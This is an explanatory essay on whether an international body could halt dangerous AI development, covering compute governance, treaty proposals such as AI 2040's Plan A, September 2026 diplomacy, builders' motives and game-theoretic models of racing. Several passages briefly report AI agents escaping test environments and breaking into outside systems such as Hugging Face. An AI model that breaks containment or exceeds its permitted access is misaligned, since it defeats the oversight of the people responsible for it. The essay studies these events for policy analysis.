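# Could a global regulatory body stop people from building dangerous AI?

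## What would a global body for dangerous AI do, and who wants one?

A global regulatory body for AI would be an international organisation with some authority over the most capable AI systems, whichever country their developers worked in. No such body exists. Some heads of government, researchers and employees of AI companies want one because they fear that future systems could help someone kill a great many people, or could escape human control. The common objection is that people will always want to build powerful technology, so a ban would only move the work to another country, another developer or a secret site. How strong this objection is depends on the proposal, and the proposals vary widely.

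### Models, compute and chips

The AI systems at issue run on models, which are very large mathematical functions. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, as it processes enormous amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A dangerous model is one whose abilities could cause mass harm, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. Experts disagree about which models count as dangerous.

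*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons, attacking safety-critical software or evading human control. This definition combines being at the frontier with being dangerous, and it is better to keep the two separate. A model stops being at the frontier within months, when someone releases a better one, but it does not become any worse at designing a nerve agent.

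Nobody can reliably tell in advance what a model will be able to do, so regulators look for something they can measure beforehand. They usually use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). More compute has generally meant a more capable model, and GovAI's researchers expected danger in particular from models trained with far more of it than any before them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. It is a rough proxy because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next.

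Compute is easier to monitor than ideas or data, which people can email across borders, because it comes from physical chips. Analysts measure it in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that performs at most about 10^15 of the relevant operations per second. If 100,000 H100s each sustain 40% of that rate, together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A site of that size needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips, so a global body would have few suppliers to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another.

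Controlling chips gives a regulator much less power over a model once it has been trained. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it on far fewer chips than training took, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Standards, inspection, licences and punishment

An international body might do any of four jobs. It could set standards for how developers test models, guard their weights or report accidents. It could inspect companies and governments to check that they are keeping their promises, which is usually called verification. It could require a licence to train or release certain models. Or it could punish anyone who does so without one. A government gives up far more when it lets an outside authority refuse its companies a licence than when it accepts a standard.

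People who speak of "an IAEA for AI" tend to blur these jobs. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made that comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 2026, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sets standards and inspects, while national regulators license reactors. When a state breaks its commitments, the agency's main recourse is to report it to the UN Security Council. An exact copy of the IAEA for AI could find and report a dangerous project, but someone else would have to stop it.

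Licensing and punishment have advocates, but not all of them want a global body to do either. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The market ban is the measure most relevant to the objection that companies would move abroad to escape the rules. A country can ban a foreign company from its market without the consent of that company's government, so a company that moved would still lose those customers. The ban would not affect a military project that needs no customers.

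The case for regulating AI internationally is that a model built in one country can cause harm in others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that malicious actors anywhere could misuse a model's skill at programming, chemistry or biology. It also raises the concern that the countries with the most to gain from AI may lack the infrastructure and training to use it. A body that offered access to AI as well as rules would have something to give its members. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a standards body that would certify whole countries and leave the companies to national regulators.

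### A ban, a halt or a slower pace

Proposals also differ in their goals. Some people, including Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, want a lasting ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to prohibit it now and not wait for another warning shot. Others want a halt until the world meets certain conditions. Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Still others would let development continue, but more slowly and in the open.

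The fullest plan for a slower pace is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. Its scenario, "Plan A", describes what they recommend, not what they predict. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence by a decade from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, announcing *AI 2040*).

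According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which is unofficial, the deal begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and all new training runs stopping, probably with checks that data centres are only running inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", meaning companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, and keep little secret except the weights. Competitors in other countries can catch up, and anyone who sees an alarming experiment can ask for a ban on it. In the mid-2030s, AI development stops again at systems that outperform top human experts, while researchers work out how to make anything smarter safe. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

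Under Plan A, each country would license and punish its own companies, with no global regulator. All of the countries could verify what the others were doing, which would require inspection on a very large scale. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first, and would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. He and his colleagues put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

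The project calls a complete stop Plan S, and its members have some sympathy for it, but they worry that treaties break. The START agreements, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lasted about thirty years. If a ban on advanced AI collapsed, the race would resume, possibly between powers on worse terms than today. A long ban would also give a secret project a long time to succeed. The project's members say the choice depends on guesses about how stable a US–China deal would be and whether somewhat more capable AI, early in the deal, would help safety research more than it endangered everyone. They also think the best version of Plan S would pause development for several years, use the time to plan, and then resume, which would make it little different from Plan A. Semafor found that critics who want faster AI development, known as accelerationists, dismissed the premise that superintelligence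 would inevitably destroy humanity.

### Motive, deterrence and denial

Any global body can try to stop someone from building dangerous AI by removing their motive, deterring them, or denying them the means. A state might want to train a dangerous model because it fears a rival will do so first. Inspectors could remove that motive by convincing it that the rival has stopped. Other states could deter it by threatening to cut off its trade or destroy its data centres, so that it still wants the model but expects to lose more than it would gain. They could also refuse to sell it chips, which can work even on a government that no threat would move.

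A deterred state starts building dangerous AI again when it stops believing the threat or thinks it can hide the work. A state cut off from chips starts again when it finds another supplier or learns to make its own. Removing the motive lasts longest and takes the fewest resources to maintain. Inspectors could ease a state's fear of a rival, but it is hard to see what they could do about other motives, such as profit or curiosity.

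Displacement occurs when a blocked activity shifts elsewhere. Training might move to a country outside the agreement, or another company might take over work the first one stopped. Developers might also switch to methods that need less compute and stay under the threshold, stockpile chips while waiting for the rules to lapse, or continue in secret where they are.

Blocked work moves elsewhere only if somebody still wants to build. Displacement is therefore a problem for deterrence and denial, but hardly one for a policy that removes the motive. The common objection combines two claims, that the motives to build AI never go away and that blocked work moves elsewhere more or less intact. A person can accept the first and reject the second, because a project that has to hide or make do with a tenth of the chips continues, but more slowly. Slowing it is enough for some of the aims above.

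Plan A uses all three levers at once. Transparency is meant to calm fears that a rival is building AI in secret. A mild form of denial is a rule Kokotajlo would like to see earlier, under which companies might have to spend 80% of their compute on customers and only 20% on research. The deterrent is the strangest part, and it is meant to deal with the chips that accumulate during a slowdown. Kokotajlo points out that if the deal failed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times the compute. His team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own machines rather than let them be captured. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, concedes that building so many data centres makes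 sense only if covert projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable, and the destruction really would happen. The last condition is the least convincing, because a government would have to destroy an enormous investment at the worst moment of a crisis.

### The position in December 2026

No international body has the power to stop a company or a government from developing an AI model. In September 2026, the idea of such a body was a top issue in world politics for about a week, and the leading AI power rejected it.

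A series of accidents had put dangerous AI on world leaders' agenda. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models during tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that by mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, for twenty countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

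The leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". They left the thresholds for later negotiation and did not ask for licences, penalties or a slowdown. The call binds nobody and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) makes clear. Testing before deployment might not have prevented the July break-ins, since those happened during tests.

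The larger weakness is that the United States, China, Britain and France all stayed away from the launch. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Third Way, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. None of those companies has its headquarters in a country whose leader signed that day.

On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as wanting to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". President Macron of France asked for the capacity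 to audit models, and said in the same speech that France meant to compete in the AI race. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the United States and China to talk to each other, as the Cold War powers once did.

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump ruled out anything more. He told reporters that America led China by at least a year and that he would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The AI Futures Project also believes America is ahead, but sees this as a reason to pursue a deal, because it thinks China would accept one while it is behind and would have less reason to if it caught up. China has meanwhile promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025.

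At home Trump chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred name for AI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers in detail. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. The government neither appoints the auditor nor prescribes tests.

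Sources disagree about how much the companies promised. Business Standard reported that they had committed to outside audits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that vets foreign investment, argues that they promised less. The signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the word "will" appears only where the text turns to regular meetings about best practice. This reading fits the quoted language better. On that reading, a company that dropped its auditor next year would not have broken any promise, and signing would not have changed its reasons for testing ever stronger models.

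Since then, the movement has come from smaller groups of countries. On 12 November Britain, which was not on the September list, issued a joint statement with Norway on closer cooperation in AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers subjects including international governance, computing power, defence and AI security.

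## Why do people, companies and states build powerful AI?

The AI companies that signed the White House accord in September still have all their reasons for building stronger models. Builders repeatedly give six ordinary motives: curiosity, status, profit, hope of great benefits, fear of a rival, and the belief that someone worse will build the technology otherwise. People who doubt that a global body could work often treat these motives as a single human drive that no treaty could reach, but a regulator's chances differ for each. For example, a large fine can cancel out the profit from building a model, but it doesn't reduce a researcher's curiosity.

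### Curiosity and status

The most famous evidence for curiosity as a motive comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only once it works. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote the remark as proof that scientists cannot resist appealing technical work. In October 1949 a committee he chaired had advised the US government against a crash programme to build the bomb, partly on moral grounds and partly because the design of the time was poor. He stopped objecting after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951.

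President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, when the design was still poor. Fear of the Soviet Union came first, and the elegant physics of a later design made it easier for reluctant scientists to go along.

AI researchers feel a similar pull. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wishes it were harder. But curious researchers need somebody else's chips to train a frontier model, unless they own a company. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model close to the frontier on 50,000 Huawei chips.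 He thinks the model began as the founder's side project.

The desire for status is harder to document because few people admit to it. When asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that America was "the most sophisticated country in the world" and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Companies compete to top benchmarks, although Graylin points out that the leader changes every week or two and may have spent ten times as much as the company that catches up.

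People can learn to admire AI companies for safety instead. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that we could judge AI companies as we judge airlines, by whether they run on time without crashing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. A global body could help by publishing companies' safety records, though these would do little to impress a president who wants to beat China.

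### Profit and the hope of great benefits

A lot of money is at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on the story investors tell about AI. Business Day noted that each new ability can help a company justify its next funding round or share listing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, leading to deaths.

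Governments nevertheless have more practice at outweighing profit than any other motive, through fines, liability and the threat of losing a market. Graylin says that China holds AI companies liable for harm to society, which gives them a reason to police themselves. Companies will also give up some money voluntarily. OpenAI put off its share listing this year while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times. *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading. A two-week wait costs investors very little, so the rise doesn't show how they would react to a two-year wait.

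Amodei gives a different reason for building AI, which is to cure disease. He began as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. As a chief executive, he has a commercial interest in talking about cures, but there was far less money in AI in 2014, so he probably hoped for them before he had that interest. He now thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

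Inspections would not remove this motive, because delay would lead to more deaths if Amodei is right. A regulator could avoid part of the conflict between safety and medical progress by restricting only dangerous models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only 93 million parameters and would run on Graylin's laptop. The conflict would remain for general systems that can do a scientist's whole job, because the abilities that would make them useful in medicine would also make them dangerous.

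### Fear of a rival, or of someone worse

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) treats the letter as the model for later warnings that started the race they warned about, since Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. Einstein came to regret signing. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone joined him. By then the project had money, momentum and other purposes, so it continued after the original fear was gone.

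American politicians talk about China in much the same way. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals do not quite match ours.

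A person who thinks AI might be catastrophic can still decide that building it is right, because they believe someone less careful would build it otherwise. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He adds that the size of the risk depends heavily on who builds AI and how.

Every developer can believe that it should build powerful AI before someone less trustworthy does. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to be more careful. Both times, people worried about the race added another company to it. A global body could weaken this belief only if it covered the developer that the others distrust most. If China stayed out, American companies could still use the same justification.

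### Does everything that can be built get built?

Another defence of the objection relies on history rather than individual motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

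Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues, and it leaves open whether research must. It would hold whether a capability arrived in 2030 or 2230, so it is no argument against a ten-year halt or a slower pace. Bostrom himself thought it worth influencing the order in which technologies arrive, and recommended slowing dangerous ones while speeding up those that protect against them. The conjecture is a problem only for people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence while the rest of science continues. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more people would be able to break such a ban.

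The conjecture is unproven, and the evidence for it is one-sided because we can list the technologies that people built, but nobody keeps a list of those they could have built and never pursued.

Most historians of technology think laws, money and users shape what gets built. They reject the stronger doctrine of technological determinism, that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. The Technology and Society article gives the web as an example. In the 1990s people treated its spread as inevitable, while Congress was passing laws that spared web companies taxes and liability. The article also quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who think determinism matters even if it is false, because influential people act on it.

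These critics are right that choices shape technology, but it does not follow that any one government can stop a technology that many groups shape, since the others can keep it going.

Amodei's own change of mind is better evidence against the claim that powerful AI is inevitable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", and Quartz reported his remark that the trillions of dollars at stake were a trap. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had flatly said others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down. Business Day reports that his reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing ability to improve itself.

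### What builders say they would do if others stopped

Some lab heads had already said they would accept a pause under the right conditions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused. He said he thought so. At the same forum, Amodei said he would prefer a slower timetable, but that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable deal with them would be very hard to reach. He said he was confident he and Hassabis could work it out if the contest were only between the two of them.

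Anthropic adopted this as a company position in June. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They argued that if one company stopped alone, it would only change who was in front. The obstacle they saw to a joint pause was an "enormous" incentive to cheat, since a company that secretly kept working might end up in the lead.

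Sceptics doubted both the danger and Anthropic's motive for proposing a pause. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the idea that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) quotes the analysts Rob Enderle, who called the post strategic marketing to investors, and Holger Mueller, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead. Mueller's question is fair, because a pause suits the leader, and that is one reason for a laggard to distrust the leader's proposal.

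On 28 July employees of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026), and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August.

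The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, so the statement was not purely a protest by staff against their leaders. Andrew Trask calculated from LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. Mowshowitz, who published the figures, noted that a much larger share of the best-known people had signed, and that xAI was notably absent.

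Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signatories were still underplaying the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising better commutes. Tim Fist objected that the signatories hadn't specified what intervention they wanted or offered evidence that would convince lawmakers. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on their own managers, but this one tried to change US government policy. Two months later, Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN.

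The companies also had other interests to protect. Four days before the statement came out, Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, and 235 companies signed it. OpenAI added its name later, Willison notes. A pause would be much harder to enforce if many companies published the weights of models close to the frontier.

In September Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's own steps since then have been modest. Besides the 14-day wait, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the company to a driver in thick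 fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

### A two-player example

A small game helps explain why a company that wants everyone to slow down would do so little by itself. Two developers, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or build. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

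Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each deciding whether to build powerful AI. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. A does better by building in either case, and so does B, so both build and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A gains 1 by building even if it is sure that B will hold back. An inspector who can only report what B is doing does not help either. Someone would have to impose a penalty greater than 1 on whoever builds, and that may not be possible with a superpower.

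The game changes if the lone builder gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its lead would not last or because it might lose control of what it built. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by building, so A holds back. If B builds, A still does better by building, getting 1 instead of 0. A no longer wants to cheat, but it fears being the only one to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

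If B restrains itself with probability q, A's average payoff is 3q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from building. Restraint is therefore better for A when q is above one half. In this version, inspectors can solve the problem without any power to punish, by raising A's estimate of q from 40% to 60%.

A pause is harder to coordinate among more developers. Suppose it depends on ten developers besides A, and a single defector would spoil it. If each independently has a 93% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 48%, just under what A needs. A body with nearly universal membership could therefore still fail because one member's compliance is in doubt.

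Inspection can also turn the first version into the second. The cheat gets the payoff of 4 only if it gets well ahead before anyone notices. If inspectors caught it early, the other side could resume work and catch up. Both would then end up near 1, which is worse for the cheat than the 3 it gave up. How much early warning inspectors could provide therefore matters as much as the penalties.

### Is the lead worth having?

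The lab heads' promises do not settle which version is closer to reality. In both, each player prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so Hassabis's answer at Davos fits either. Anthropic's promise to stop if the others do goes further, since a developer tempted by the payoff of 4 would not stop merely because everyone else had. But Anthropic gives up nothing by making that promise until the others stop. The small steps it has taken on its own also fit both versions, because in each a player who expects the others to build should build too.

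The two versions differ in how much a developer would gain by building alone. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies the largest possible gain. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think the gain is much smaller. They say the contest has no finish line, and that leads are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Companies also train models on the outputs of rivals' models, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that moves faster gives its rivals more to copy. Some leads last for decades, as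 with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Arbel and Tokson say these depend on factories and tacit skills that are harder to copy than software.

Recursive self-improvement is the main weakness in their case. A developer whose AI improved itself quickly enough could pull away before anyone copied it. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to prevent this. But they wrote in May, and Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Faster self-improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system, in which case it would gain nothing from being first. Faster self-improvement could therefore push the payoff towards 4 or well below 2, depending on which effect is larger.

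A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, builds these considerations into a two-player model. The results depend on the gap in ability between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, called Trust, both players would like to pause but fear that the other will exploit them, much as in the assurance game. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei has Subversion in mind, because he wants both a slowdown and tighter controls on chips for China. In the model, cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end Subversion, which ends only when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more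 to end Subversion than another export ban would.

### Are America and China in the same race?

Graylin thinks the American account of the race rests on a false premise. In his view, China mainly wants AI good enough to use throughout its economy, and aims to have it in about 70% of industry within four or five years. When the United States offered to sell it Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks perform about twice as well as Huawei's, China declined because it wanted to build up its own chip makers. A country trying to reach superintelligence as fast as possible would have bought them. He adds that China already regulates AI more heavily than America or Europe, and that its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release.

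If he is right, China would gain less from building powerful AI alone than Washington assumes, and Americans are racing against a threat they overestimate. Arbel and Tokson warn that such a fear can become self-fulfilling, because each side sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and invests more in response.

Graylin's evidence is less decisive than he suggests. A government preparing for a long contest might also refuse foreign chips so that nobody could cut off its supply later. He concedes that one or two Chinese labs do want to match the most ambitious American ones, and says Chinese models score within two or three percentage points of the leading American models on benchmarks. Even if China doesn't believe the race has a finish line, it could build AI as powerful as America's a few months later.

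The assurance version fits the big American companies fairly well. They compete for short leads, several of their leaders say they would stop if the rest did, and one government could inspect them all. The US government talks as though it were in the first version, with a prize worth racing for. Its belief about what winning would bring could block an agreement even if the belief is wrong. Evidence or a serious accident could change that belief, whereas they could not change a fixed human drive.

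The table shows which motives a policing body could remove, which it could only outweigh with a penalty, and which it could not touch.

| Motive | What the builders' record shows | What a policing body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Made Oppenheimer stop objecting, but did not pay for the bomb | Not touch it; could withhold the chips that frontier work needs |
| Status | Strong in political speeches, seldom admitted | Hardly touch it; could give companies safety records to compete over |
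| Profit | Huge sums at stake, though companies accept small delays | Outweigh it for companies through fines, liability and market bans; little effect on military projects |
| Hope of great benefits | Amodei's stated reason for entering the field in 2014 | Not touch it; could reduce the conflict by leaving safe medical models alone |
| Fear of a rival | The main reason American politicians give for not slowing down | Remove much of it, if inspectors can show in time that the rival has stopped |
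| Belief that someone worse would build it | Led worried people to found new AI companies | Remove it only if the distrusted builder is also under inspection |

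## Have people given up technologies they had strong reasons to build?

People have left valuable technologies unbuilt many times, usually with no international inspectors to stop them. The relevance of these cases to AI depends on why people stopped. Someone who stops because a technology doesn't work will start again once it does, so such cases are weak evidence about whether people can resist a tempting technology.

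AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, runs the *Resisted technological temptations project*. The group looks for cases where someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology but decided against it because of other considerations, such as ethical concerns or risks to other people. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

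### Three expensive refusals

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year of damage from global warming. Nobody has tried it on any serious scale. For about thirty years, most climate scientists treated even research on it as taboo. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo by publishing an essay on geoengineering by the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen. Within two years, the number of geoengineering papers had risen more than twentyfold.

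Outdoor geoengineering experiments remain very rare. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in Sweden that would have tested their equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. Harvard postponed the flight and ended the project in 2024. Opponents say nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and one reason the evidence is lacking is that they stop the experiments.

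*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, estimates that the countries that restricted nuclear power gave up billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold, according to AI Impacts. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost by a steady fraction. Then orders fell, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

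In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and estimates that the world lost trillions of dollars and 100,000 to a million lives without them. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. The main obstacle was the ethics boards that American law has required since 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board that approves a trial takes the blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it for the people who die waiting for a vaccine.

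AI Impacts' main doubt about all three cases is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. A vaccine maker would have sold about as many doses a month later. People who breathe cleaner air because of nuclear power don't pay the power company for the health benefits. So the decision-makers may have turned down something closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

This doubt seems weaker for geoengineering. A large country that received 5% of the benefit would gain at least $50 billion a year at a cost of at most $10 billion, so even a selfish government should be tempted to deploy it. But most of that benefit lies decades away, and a government that acted alone would be blamed for the next failed monsoon whether or not it had caused it. AI Impacts finds it unsurprising that nobody has deployed the technology, but the lack of research is harder to explain without the taboo.

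### A longer list of unbuilt machines

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has counted about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, and said that many of them needed much more investigation. His examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller wanted to build. His list also includes most of the countries that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes.

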